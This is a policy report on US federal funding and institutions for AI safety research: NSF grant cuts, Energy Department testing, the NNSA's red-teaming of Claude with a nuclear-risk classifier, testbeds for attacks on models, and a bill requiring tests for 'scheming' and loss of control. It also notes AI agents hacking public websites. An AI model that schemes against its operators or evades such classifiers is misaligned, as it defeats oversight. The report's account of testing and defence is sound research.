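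According to NSF's *Updates on Priorities* (2025), the agency ended awards that didn't match its programme goals or priorities, including work on diversity, equity and inclusion, environmental justice, and misinformation. It said that research whose benefits were limited to particular groups, such as people of one race or sex, did not fit its priorities. It ended the awards under a clause in its standard grant conditions and refused to hear appeals, on the grounds that it wasn't accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

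These rules leave it unclear whether NSF will fund AI fairness research. NSF still allows research that focuses on characteristics such as race or disability when they are "intrinsic to the research question". A study of whether a face recognition system makes more mistakes on people with darker skin should qualify, because it has to compare groups. But an official could still decide that its benefits are too narrow. NSF says it has no list of forbidden words, so applicants have to guess what it will accept.

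NSF will not fund research meant to combat misinformation if someone could use the results to restrict Americans' constitutionally protected speech. This probably excludes a tool that finds AI-written falsehoods about an election on social media, but probably not one like HaloScope, which checks a language model's own answers.

Computing research lost less than education or social science. In an early count of 1,043 terminated grants, Grant Witness's *NSF Summary* lists 85 from the computing directorate, worth $44.6 million, or about 8 percent of the terminated grants and 7 percent of the money. The directorate's total doesn't separate AI fairness or trust from other subjects, so it is unclear how many AI safety projects NSF ended because of their subject.

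### Cuts aimed at universities

NSF also stopped grants because of which university held them. Nearly 200 of the terminations by May 2025 were part of a general cancellation of Harvard's grants, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). At the end of July, the administration suspended 280 NSF grants to UCLA, many of them in mathematics, computing and the physical sciences.

These cuts may have damaged AI safety research more than the new priorities did. Harvard had a role in one of the two initial SLES projects that dealt mainly with generative AI, and UCLA had a role in the other. Both projects were less than two years old, so the Harvard cancellation probably interrupted the first and the UCLA suspension may have interrupted the second, although NSF had not said it would stop funding research on either subject.

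| Action | NSF grants | Value | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminations from April to 21 May 2025, except Harvard's | About 1,550 | Most of $1.4 billion | Mainly the subject |
| Harvard terminations, by May 2025 | Nearly 200 | Part of the same $1.4 billion | The university |
| UCLA suspensions, July 2025 | 280 | $179 million, of which $90 million was unspent | The university |
| Berkeley suspensions, April 2026 | 18 | No total found | Alleged failure to disclose foreign funding |
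| Termination, May 2026 | 1 | No total found | The subject (diversity) |

The UCLA figures come from Shan (2025), *NSF Grant Suspensions at UCLA total $90M lost in value*, and the 2026 figures from Ross (2026), *New Grant Disruptions at NSF*. Ross reports that the Berkeley researchers were baffled because they had received no foreign funding. Ross, who works for Grant Witness, sees the suspensions as a new way to punish a university whose staff had won in court. A judge had already restored two of the 18 grants after an earlier cancellation, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

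Suspensions are also harder to count. They aren't final decisions, so they don't appear in public grant records, and by May 2026 NSF had not updated its own list of terminations for almost a year.

### The court cases

University of California researchers won the first important ruling for NSF grants on 23 June 2025, when a federal court in San Francisco ordered the agency to restore awards to the university's researchers that it had ended by form letter. NSF reinstated 114 awards within a week, but some researchers had already left their jobs. The agency kept the awards' original end dates, so researchers who had lost two months had to apply for extra time.

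The order protected only people connected with the University of California. Education researchers brought a separate case, which was still in progress in summer 2026. In July 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the administration from using a change in its priorities as grounds for ending billions of dollars in grants, according to Gillies (2026), *Federal Judge Rules Trump Administration Can Not Terminate Billions in Federal Grants*. NSF had given that reason for its 2025 terminations, but it is unclear whether the ruling applies to the agency.

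On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the administration's appeal over University of California grants that two federal agencies had tried to cancel (CBS News, *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*, 2026). The decision left in place orders to restore roughly $1 billion in research grants, according to LAist's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026).

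In June 2026 NSF proposed new grant conditions, including different rules on termination, to match a rule that the White House budget office had drafted (AIP's *The Week of June 29, 2026* (2026)). If the new conditions make it easier to end a grant when priorities change, researchers who accept them will have a weaker case for challenging a termination in court.

### Fewer new grants

Congress gave NSF more than twice what the president had requested for fiscal year 2026. The administration then asked again to cut the agency's research budget by more than half, this time for fiscal year 2027.

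However, NSF was slow to spend its budget. It made about 8,650 awards in fiscal year 2025, the fewest since 1985, according to AAU, an association of research universities. Partway through fiscal year 2026 it had made 2,179, compared with 3,744 at the same point in 2025 and an average of 5,865 in the four years before that. A researcher with a new idea about AI safety could therefore fail to get a grant even though Congress had protected the budget and NSF had no objection to the subject.

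The delay had several causes. The autumn 2025 government shutdown accounted for most of a 38-working-day pause in grantmaking, the longest recent pause listed by Grant Witness (2026). Some programme managers didn't learn their budgets until mid-June 2026, five months after Congress had approved them, according to a Science article cited in the higheredscience newsletter's *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*. Managers rarely recommend proposals before they know how much they can spend.

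NSF director Panchanathan resigned in spring 2025, soon after signing the new priorities. The agency also planned layoffs, which were on hold that May. In April 2026 the administration eliminated the board that oversees the agency's funding decisions (van Deelen (2026), in *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets by Up to 30%*).

Social science may be the next field to lose NSF funding. In November 2026, researchers sued to stop NSF from phasing out an office that funds 64 percent of American social science research, according to Law360's *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit*. Economists, psychologists and sociologists do much of the work on how people use AI and how it affects them. Without them, it would be harder to study the Pennsylvania workshop's third kind of safety, which depends on how people understand and trust a system.

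### What NSF started instead

After the White House published the AI Action Plan, NSF's acting head promised four initiatives within weeks: new AI institutes, language models for science, testbeds, and the next phase of the research resource (Stone, *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone*). Three larger or newer efforts followed in 2026.

| Initiative | Announced | Money | Purpose | Safety research |
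|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI institutes | 2025 | Not given | Basic AI research, and AI for health, education, chemistry and materials | Not a named subject |
| Language models for science | 2025 | Not given | Tools for scientists | Not a named subject |
| Testbeds | 2025 | Not given | Evaluating AI systems in realistic settings | Yes, in part |
| X-Labs | May 2026 | $1.5 billion | Independent teams working on problems that suit neither universities nor companies | Possible, but not a named subject |
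| State and regional AI hubs | August 2026 | $100 million | Computing, data and training | None named; could supply computing |
| AI research operations centre | September 2026 | Not given | Wider access to computing | None named; could supply computing |

X-Labs is the largest and most disputed of these. Congress included no money for it in the fiscal year 2026 budget. On 18 June, a memo told staff in one unit for mathematics and physical sciences that their budget would fall 30 percent, from $260 million to about $182 million. It also told them to withdraw grants they had recommended, without telling the researchers. Unnamed sources suspected that NSF was freeing up money for X-Labs. Van Deelen quotes a critic who pointed out that Congress had told NSF not to cut any directorate by more than 5 percent from its 2024 level. A deep cut to one unit doesn't necessarily break that rule, but the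 biology directorate as a whole lost $200 million.

NSF can pay X-Labs teams through "other transactions", flexible agreements that defence agencies also use. These agreements could help a safety team that wants to hire engineers and build expensive tools, which ordinary university grants rarely allow. But the team would have to compete with every other field of science.

The hubs and the operations centre could ease the shortage of computing power at universities. NSF says the hubs are for "AI-enabled scientific discovery", and *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) describes the centre as a way to give researchers what they need to develop AI. Safety researchers could apply to use both, but would still need funding for their salaries.

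## Energy Department laboratories as places to test AI

The Energy Department has computing power that many university researchers lack. In 2024 its 17 national laboratories operated four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers, according to its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with NIST. The laboratories also employ experts on nuclear weapons, chemistry and biology, and have computers approved for classified information.

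Few other organisations have all of these. A university could hire biologists and rent computers, but its researchers couldn't check a model's answer about a weapon against classified information. AI companies have the same problem. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a report from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says that progress on nuclear risks is difficult without nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information.

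Energy officials were asking for the work of testing AI before Biden signed his 2023 executive order. Nextgov's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach* (2023) reports on a hearing at which a senior official named Turk said the department could develop ways to assess and red-team AI models. He and Rick Stevens, a laboratory director at Argonne National Laboratory, described the laboratories as a key asset for AI research. Turk said the laboratories also worked for other agencies.

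### Biden's tasks and the agreement with NIST

Biden's order directed the Department of Energy to plan tools for testing AI models for weapons and infrastructure threats. The department said it was also to develop guardrails against those threats and to use its computers and testbeds to build new models for science, energy and national security.

In July and August 2024, officials signed an agreement dividing AI testing between the Energy Department and NIST, which acted through the AI Safety Institute.

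| Subject | Energy Department | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Leads classified and unclassified tests | No testing role named |
| Chemical and biological threats | Carries out classified and unclassified tests | Leads unclassified tests |
| Hacking, autonomy and loss of control | No testing role named | Leads unclassified tests |
| Access to companies' models | Uses the access that NIST negotiates | Negotiates for both |
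| Testbeds | Shares supercomputers and classified cloud systems where possible | Can ask to use them |

NIST and the Energy Department could both test a model for chemical and biological dangers. For example, NIST might find that a model did well on ordinary laboratory questions, and the Energy Department could then use classified information to check whether the model would help someone make a weapon. The department could tell NIST staff the result only if they had security clearances and a need to know.

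The agreement runs for five years, to August 2029, but either side can leave with 30 days' notice. It isn't legally binding and commits no money or staff.

### The FASST initiative

In July 2024 the Department of Energy also proposed a much larger programme, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). In *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it promised "safe, trustworthy" AI for scientific discovery, energy research and national security.

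FASST had four parts: preparing the department's scientific data for training AI, building faster computers, developing safe and secure models, and applying AI to particular sciences. The third part had safety in its title, but Lockwood, a researcher who keeps notes on the programme, summarised it as developing frontier models for science. Safety research would probably have been a small part of FASST even with full funding.

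Funding for FASST was supposed to come from the Department of Energy AI Act, a bipartisan bill that would have provided $2.4 billion a year for five years, according to Utility Dive. According to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*, the bill would also have required the department to evaluate AI risks, but it is defunct. In November 2024, FASST still had no funding, and the department was asking the public for advice about it. The Genesis Mission later replaced FASST.

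Another bipartisan Senate bill, the TEST AI Act, dealt more directly with testing. It proposed a pilot testbed where the laboratories and NIST would develop ways to measure AI systems, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill calls for Energy, NIST team-up on AI evaluations*.

### Testing a model against nuclear secrets

Grading a model's answers about nuclear weapons is difficult because the people who know the right answers can't share them with the company that developed the model. Even a list of which answers the model got right could reveal a secret.

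In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA staff could compare the model's answers with what they knew and tell Anthropic only what it was allowed to know.

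Biden's October 2024 memorandum put the NNSA in charge of testing frontier models for nuclear and radiological risks on behalf of the whole government, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*. The agency had 120 days to seek a way to run these tests quickly, using both automated questions and human red-teamers. That deadline fell in February 2025, a month after Trump took office. The testing role continued under Trump, and the Department of Energy's *What is Super Intelligence?* page still lists nuclear, chemical and biological threats among the subjects of the department's adversarial tests.

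Anthropic has described the red-teaming in general terms but has not said what the NNSA found, so the public can't tell how much help Claude would have given someone trying to build a weapon.

### The 2025 nuclear classifier

After about a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories in much the same way that a spam filter sorts email. They wanted it to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They built it in five steps:

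1. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs, leaving out anything too secret for Anthropic to see.
2. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.
3. Starting from examples that the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated artificial test prompts, some worrying and some harmless. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and the NNSA checked the results.
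5. Anthropic revised the classifier and repeated the test.

The artificial prompts protected both sides' secrets. The NNSA didn't need to read users' conversations, and Anthropic didn't need to see classified information.

In this test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. Since it made no false alarms, all its errors were worrying prompts that it missed. The share of test prompts that were worrying must therefore satisfy

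share × 5.2% = 3.8%,

which gives about 73 percent. If there were 300 prompts, only about 81 were harmless. Even if those 81 were a random sample of harmless conversations, a perfect score on them would be consistent with a true false alarm rate of up to about 3.6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The classifier may also have done better than it would on new prompts, because Anthropic revised it after seeing earlier results.

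As with TrojAI's detectors, most alarms could be false in real use, because almost all conversations are harmless. If 100 conversations in a million were worrying and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the rest, fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct.

Anthropic got false alarms when it tried the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second AI system, which summarised several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless.

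The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know the company had switched it on. This is encouraging, but the red-teamers were using deliberately worrying prompts, which a careful attacker might avoid. Anthropic judged that the classifier worked well in practice but gave no error rates for real conversations.

Anthropic offered to share its approach with other companies, but this kind of monitoring works only when a company can see what its users are asking. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately could leave the classifier out.

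The Frontier Model Forum suggests that testers could avoid most of the secrecy by studying whether AI makes it easier to get past the physical and computer security of nuclear sites. The experts it consulted considered the theft of nuclear material one of the most serious dangers. Testing for this requires much less knowledge of weapons, but it would not show whether a model could help design a weapon, so the NNSA's tests would still be necessary.

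### AI security at Oak Ridge, Livermore and other laboratories

Much of the laboratories' other AI security work is public. The Center for AI Security Research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee studies how attackers could fool or misuse AI systems. Its partners include DARPA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Air Force Research Laboratory, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*.

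The centre's clearest result is Lantern, software that lets people without specialist training design an attack on an AI system and quickly see whether it works. Young, Brogan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lantern* that most earlier research measured performance across a whole data set. An average over 10,000 photographs wouldn't tell a port's security manager, for example, whether a certain sticker on a lorry would hide it from a certain camera.

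Lantern tests one attack at a time. The centre planned a second tool, Photon, to test large numbers of models. The centre's director, Edmon Begoli, said human assessments take months, which is too slow for an agency that wants to start using a system within weeks.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California and the Energy Department's cybersecurity office have built two testbeds for the energy industry. The first, Mjölnir, opened in April 2026. Electricity companies and their suppliers can upload a model, attack it in several ways and measure how easily it misbehaves or leaks private data, according to the department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). They can also compare models before choosing one.

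Stormbreaker followed in July. It tests language models and agents in simulated power systems, and the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways of using it. Suppose a company wants an agent to help restore electricity after a storm:

- **Configuration transfer.** Testers change one part of the setup at a time, such as the agent's instructions, its tools or the simulated grid. If the agent fails only when they remove one tool, they know how much it depends on that tool.
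- **Limit discovery.** Testers make the task harder until the agent fails. They might start with two broken power lines, then try five, then ten with some false sensor readings.

An ordinary benchmark gives every model the same tasks, which makes models easy to compare but shows little about how one will behave in a different setting. Stormbreaker's results could be more useful to an individual company but harder to compare with another company's results. The department announced both testbeds without giving results for any model, so there is little public evidence yet of what the tests have shown.

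Sandia National Laboratories, which helped test TrojAI's detectors, leads four projects on protecting energy systems from attackers who use AI. The same cybersecurity office funds all four, according to Sandia's *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*.

### The Genesis Mission

The department's largest AI programme, the Genesis Mission, aims to use AI in science. Trump ordered it on 24 November 2025 and told the department to build a platform where researchers could train models and agents on the government's scientific data. Eadicicco reports in *Trump's new executive order brings together Big Tech, academics and the government* that the laboratories would work on it with technology companies and universities.

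The mission had no defined budget when Trump announced it, but by April 2026 the department was offering $293 million for work on 26 scientific and technical challenges. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios told a House committee on 22 July that federal agencies would spend $5 billion on AI for science. The money is to come from agencies including NSF and NASA. Kratsios expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027, so much of the $5 billion may be diverted from other research.

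By July, agencies had chosen 278 projects for the awards from more than 5,000 applications, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). By 8 October, the total had reached 297.

The October announcement included 12 larger awards totaling $159 million. The average award, about $13 million, was more than CAISI's yearly budget, although a project may last several years. The winners listed in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) include projects on fusion, RNA, particle physics, geothermal energy, rare earths, enzymes, microchips, particle accelerators and quantum computing. None of those nine is mainly about AI safety or evaluation.

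To succeed, some of the teams will still have to make their AI reliable. The accelerator project, led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, aims to have AI run the machines autonomously, so its researchers will need to know that the AI won't damage the machines. But a team can solve that problem for its own equipment without producing a method that others can use.

The mission has two clearer links to safety, both about protecting AI systems from attackers. Its 26 challenges include cybersecurity for AI-driven tools, and the department described Mjölnir as advancing the mission. The mission's announcements contain much less about whether a model might deceive its operators or pursue the wrong goal.

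In August 2026 NIST signed an agreement with the department's Office of Science to join the mission and use AI to speed up research. The new agreement doesn't cancel the two agencies' 2024 agreement to work together on testing AI for dangers.

### The Senate proposal for compulsory testing

Two senators want to give the department a much stronger role in safety. On 29 September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). CAISI's testing is voluntary, but the bill would make testing compulsory for the largest models:

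- **Which models.** The bill covers any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion calculations a second, would need about 116 days to do that many.
- **What developers must do.** They must take part in the programme and hand over code, training data, model weights and other details when the department asks.
- **Penalties.** No developer may release a covered model without complying. The fine is at least $1 million a day.
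- **What the department must do.** It has 90 days to start a testing programme and 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

Under the bill, the Energy Department would test AI for weapons risks, threats to infrastructure, loss of human control, and "scheming", in which a model deceives its designers or operators. The department would also advise Congress on how to prevent or manage artificial superintelligence, including by nationalising it. The bill uses that term for AI that could match or exceed people at most tasks and might escape human control, a much narrower meaning than the administration's "Super Intelligence".

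The bill's definition of loss of control includes any case in which a model "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that wrote 600 words when its operator asked for 500 could count. Testers would need a narrower definition to produce useful figures.

#### Arguments for the bill

Supporters argue that the government needs reliable information before it can regulate well. MacKenzie emphasised in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that the department would collect evidence to guide federal oversight. MIRI, a research group that considers superintelligence a threat to everyone, praised the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) for requiring disclosure before release and focusing on the gravest dangers.

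MIRI also wanted the bill to cover models before training and during use inside the company, since a dangerous model could do harm before its release. The bill may already cover some of this, because it counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run and lets the department request information before a release. But the ban applies only to releasing a model, so a company could keep using a dangerous one internally.

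The laboratories' facilities are a good reason to choose the Energy Department over NIST. The department could use its classified computers to test a company's model with information the company isn't allowed to see. This advantage is largest for nuclear weapons and smallest for the bill's other subjects, such as civil liberties and the labour market, in which the laboratories have no special expertise.

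#### Arguments against the bill

*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that compulsory testing would take time and money away from keeping America ahead in AI. It also quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

The bill doesn't require models to pass a test, so a developer could cooperate fully, receive a worrying report and release its model anyway. Ball's concern is still reasonable, because the bill gives the department no deadline for finishing a test and doesn't say exactly when a developer has complied. Officials could delay a release by continuing to ask for information. Congress could reduce this risk by setting a time limit, as Trump did in his June 2026 order, which capped early access at 30 days.

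The bill also bases its threshold on the amount of training rather than on what a model can do, so a company that found a more efficient way to train a dangerous model might stay below it. The department could propose a better definition, but Congress would have to approve it. The bill provides no money, although the department would need staff and computers to test very complex software within months.

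The department would also have a conflict of interest similar to CAISI's. Through the Genesis Mission, it works with technology companies to spread the use of AI, and a bad test result could embarrass one of its partners. The bill calls for independent assessments where feasible, which might help. But both these assessments and the department's own testing would be classified, so the public might never learn that a model had done badly.

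#### No vote by September 2026

Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote a year after they introduced the bill. In a letter reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they cited recent cases of AI agents hacking into public websites and systems and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation and indicated that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax". Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so support from both parties helps, but Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had also stalled by the end of September, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

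## Counting what the government spends on AI safety research

The federal government publishes a yearly total for AI research spending but none for AI safety research. The total for fiscal year 2024 was $3.9 billion. Reasonable estimates of safety spending that year range from about $18 million to nearly $400 million, depending mainly on what counts as safety.

### Why there is no official total

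Federal budgets have lines for AI but not for AI safety. The closest thing to a government-wide account is a yearly supplement to the president's budget from NITRD, the programme that coordinates computing research. The latest edition, *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), describes six subjects within AI research but gives no dollar figure for any of them. One is the security and resilience of AI systems, including their interpretability and controllability, and another is standards and evaluation.

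Some of the spending is also not public. IARPA and the National Security Agency take part in NITRD, but neither has a row in its budget tables, so spending on TrojAI and BENGAL doesn't appear there. DARPA has a row, with $322.3 million for AI in fiscal year 2024, but NITRD doesn't break this down by programme.

Agencies also label similar work differently. NITRD's *Appendix C* (2024) lists 17 programmes under the heading "Ensure the safety and security of AI systems", but not their costs. They include DARPA research on trustworthy autonomous systems, but also a NASA project to protect aircraft from false GPS signals and a committee that advises on new biotechnologies. A count of the programmes under this heading would miss the AI Safety Institute, which appears under headings on ethics and on partnerships with companies. It would also miss NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) programme,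 which may have been left out because NSF had no new call for proposals planned.

Grant records don't solve the problem. CSET's *Spurring Science* used a database of 235,692 competitive grants from 45 agencies and warned that agencies report their grants in very different ways. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025) instead searched 40,514 federal grant announcements for AI terms, checked the matches by hand, and found AI-related grants that the government's spending records had not captured.

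### The official count of AI research

NITRD has counted AI research since the budget request for fiscal year 2020, after an executive order called for a standard method. Agencies sort their computing research into 12 categories, one of which is AI. They then estimate how much of the work in the other 11 also involves AI. For example, an agency would report a chip designed for neural networks under AI and a robot under robotics, but might also count part of the robot's cost as AI research.

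| Millions of dollars | 2024 (actual) | 2025 (estimated) | 2026 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research mainly about AI | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
| AI work in other categories | 1,674.3 | 1,833.9 | 988.8 |
| Total | 3,911.3 | 4,191.3 | 2,822.8 |

"Actual" here means the money agencies had authority to spend in fiscal year 2024, which is not quite the same as what they paid out. The 2026 column shows what the president requested. Congress gave the main research agencies more than he asked for, so the final figure will probably be higher.

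The totals also depend heavily on agencies' estimates. The previous edition (NITRD 2024) put AI research for fiscal year 2024 at about $3.0 billion, roughly $900 million less than the later edition's figure for the same year. The Energy Department, NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) each account for more than $200 million of the difference. Part of the NIH increase came from its large data management and analysis programme, which itself hardly grew. NIH counted about 30 percent of the programme as AI in the earlier edition and 40 percent in the later one, which added $135 million to the AI total.

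Two counts of AI spending can differ even on whether it is rising, as they do for NSF. In its budget request, NSF put its AI funding at $636 million for fiscal year 2024 and asked for $655 million for 2026, an increase of 3 percent. NITRD's figures for NSF fall 37 percent over the same period, from $825 million to $517 million.

The gap is larger still at NIH. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026) identified 9,363 projects involving AI in fiscal year 2025, with an average award of $675,129. Multiplying the two gives $6.3 billion, five times the $1.26 billion that NITRD estimated for NIH that year. The larger figure includes the whole cost of each project, even if AI was only a small part of it, such as a study of a cancer drug that used AI to read scans.

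Outsiders sometimes repeat the official total without these qualifications. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes $3.3 billion as what the government invested in non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. That was President Biden's request, and about a fifth of it was for DARPA and the rest of the Defense Department. Calling the total non-defence is an understandable mistake, because NITRD's website also describes its count as "nondefense".

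### Outside estimates of the safety share

Two outside estimates for 2024 both put American government spending on AI safety at $10 million, but they counted different programmes.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, adds up grants from foundations, companies and governments. It covers only research on the risks of advanced AI, such as human extinction, and excludes fairness, privacy and disinformation. Its total for 2024 was $111.2 million worldwide. The only American government programme in that total was SLES, at $10 million.

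This estimate's main weakness is that it leaves out NIST, DARPA and IARPA. NIST's AI Safety Institute was testing frontier models for dangerous abilities that year, which fits the post's definition better than most of the SLES projects on robots and self-driving cars. The estimate also counts all of the SLES money as NSF's, although the post notes that a quarter came from Open Philanthropy.

The second estimate comes from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) compared the AI Safety Institute's maximum of $10 million with what Britain, the European Union, Canada and Singapore had announced for their own institutes. The group acknowledged that the comparison was not like for like. The comparison is reasonable evidence that the American institute was small, but weak evidence about the country's total spending on safety, because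 it ignores every other agency.

The two estimates don't overlap, so adding them gives $20 million. This is close to the result of a narrow count of federal programmes.

### Fiscal year 2024, counted narrowly

Fiscal year 2024, which ended in September 2024, is the latest year for which NITRD gives actual figures. A narrow count includes only programmes whose stated purpose is AI safety:

- **The AI Safety Institute: $10 million.** This assumes that NIST gave the institute everything Congress allowed.
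- **SLES: $7.5 million to $10 million.** NSF planned to spend $10 million a year. The lower figure assumes that NSF kept to this plan and spread the private money evenly over the programme's two years, and it leaves the private money out.
- **The Technology Modernization Fund award to the institute: nothing to $10 million.** The institute received the money in July 2024, so it probably spent much of it in the following fiscal year. The higher figure counts the whole award when the institute received it.

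Federal spending on AI safety research totals between $17.5 million and $30 million, or 0.4 to 0.8 percent of federal spending on AI research. This total leaves out the NNSA's tests of Anthropic's Claude for nuclear risks, which had a clear safety purpose but no published cost.

### Fiscal year 2024, counted broadly

A broad count includes all research on evaluating AI systems and making them robust and secure, whatever the agencies call it. No agency publishes how much it spends on this research, so the count uses an assumed share of each larger budget. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

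| Budget | Amount | Low assumption | Low count | High assumption | High count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, research mainly about AI | 41.6 | Half | 20.8 | All | 41.6 |
| All agencies, AI work within cybersecurity and privacy | 151.1 | A quarter | 37.8 | All | 151.1 |
| NNSA, research mainly about AI | 60.0 | None | 0 | Half | 30.0 |
| DARPA, research mainly about AI | 322.3 | A tenth | 32.2 | A third | 107.4 |
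| NSF, research mainly about AI | 550.0 | Only the public share of SLES | 7.5 | A tenth | 55.0 |
| Technology Modernization Fund award | 10.0 | None | 0 | All | 10.0 |
| Total | | | 98.3 | | 395.1 |

The result is roughly $100 million to $395 million, or 2.5 to 10 percent of federal AI research. The fractions are judgements, but there are reasons for them:

- **NIST** does a lot of work on measuring AI, but its AI research also includes computer hardware modelled on the brain.
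- **Cybersecurity** is the least certain line. It mixes protecting AI systems with using AI to protect other computers. NITRD's examples put security problems unique to AI, such as an attacker exploiting flaws in a system's goals, in the main AI category. Much of the $151.1 million may therefore have nothing to do with AI safety.
- **NNSA** also uses AI to make developing nuclear warheads faster and cheaper. Biden's request for fiscal year 2025 included $30 million to start building computing systems for red-teaming AI models, which suggests that the agency had spent little on them before.
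- **DARPA** was paying for research on reliable AI, but also for AI that flies combat aircraft and software that helps people work across cultures. Each additional tenth of its AI budget adds $32 million to the count.
- **NSF** supports some relevant work through its general computing grants, but there is no public figure for how much.

Even the high count includes nothing for IARPA and none of the $359.4 million that the rest of the Defense Department spent on research mainly about AI. Counting a tenth of that would add $36 million. DARPA also reported no AI work within its $185.4 million cybersecurity budget, although some of those projects may have used or studied AI.

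The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest for the same year. The narrow count is too small for most purposes because it excludes programmes such as TrojAI that studied hidden behaviour in models without calling the work safety. The top of the broad count is probably too large because it treats all AI-related cybersecurity research as safety research. Anyone who cites a figure for federal spending on AI safety should therefore name the programmes it includes.

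A narrow count for fiscal year 2026 would probably be lower than the 2024 count, because SLES had stopped taking proposals and AI Forge had announced no awards. That leaves little besides NIST's centre, which had $10 million to $15 million.

### Comparison with the Genesis Mission

The centre's $10 million is 0.2 percent of the $5 billion the White House has committed to AI for science through the Genesis Mission. The two figures measure different things, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the administration's priorities.

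The $10 million is one year's limit for a single office that mostly pays staff to test models and write guidance. Kovac says the $5 billion will pay for research awards, scientific data sets and research facilities, but doesn't say how many years it covers. Building a laboratory costs more than testing a model, so equal budgets would not be a sensible goal.

The comparison also leaves out the AI security research that DARPA and other agencies fund outside the centre, and the safety work within the Genesis Mission, whose challenges include protecting AI tools from attackers. The 0.4 to 0.8 percent from the narrow count is a fairer measure of priorities because it compares safety spending with spending on all AI research in the same year.

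### Federal research as a whole

AI is a small part of federal spending on research and development. The Congressional Research Service estimated the total at $192.2 billion for fiscal year 2025, and NITRD's estimate of AI spending that year was about 2.2 percent of that amount.

Out of every $100,000 the government spent on research and development in 2025, about $2,180 was for AI. If safety spending was the same as in the 2024 counts, between $9 and $16 of the $100,000 was for programmes whose stated purpose was AI safety, or between $51 and $206 by the broad definition.

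For fiscal year 2026, the president requested $181.4 billion for research and development, 6 percent less than the year before. NITRD's figures imply a 33 percent cut for AI research. But agencies' estimates for past years tend to be higher than their requests, as NITRD points out, so some of the apparent cut may come from comparing a request with an estimate.

The White House plans a further decline in 2027, with a budget request that would cut research and development spending outside defence by 10 percent, according to *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026). Spending on AI safety could still rise. The House Science Committee reports that funding for NIST's AI work would grow from $56 million to $73 million, with nearly all of the increase going to the centre, while NIST's work on quantum science and biotechnology would shrink.

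Under that request, AI would rise from 3 percent of NIST's budget to 8.5 percent. Most of that change would come from cuts to the rest of the agency, including $663 million in one-time projects that Congress had added for 2026. The increase in dollars is therefore a better measure of how much more AI work NIST could do than the increase in share.
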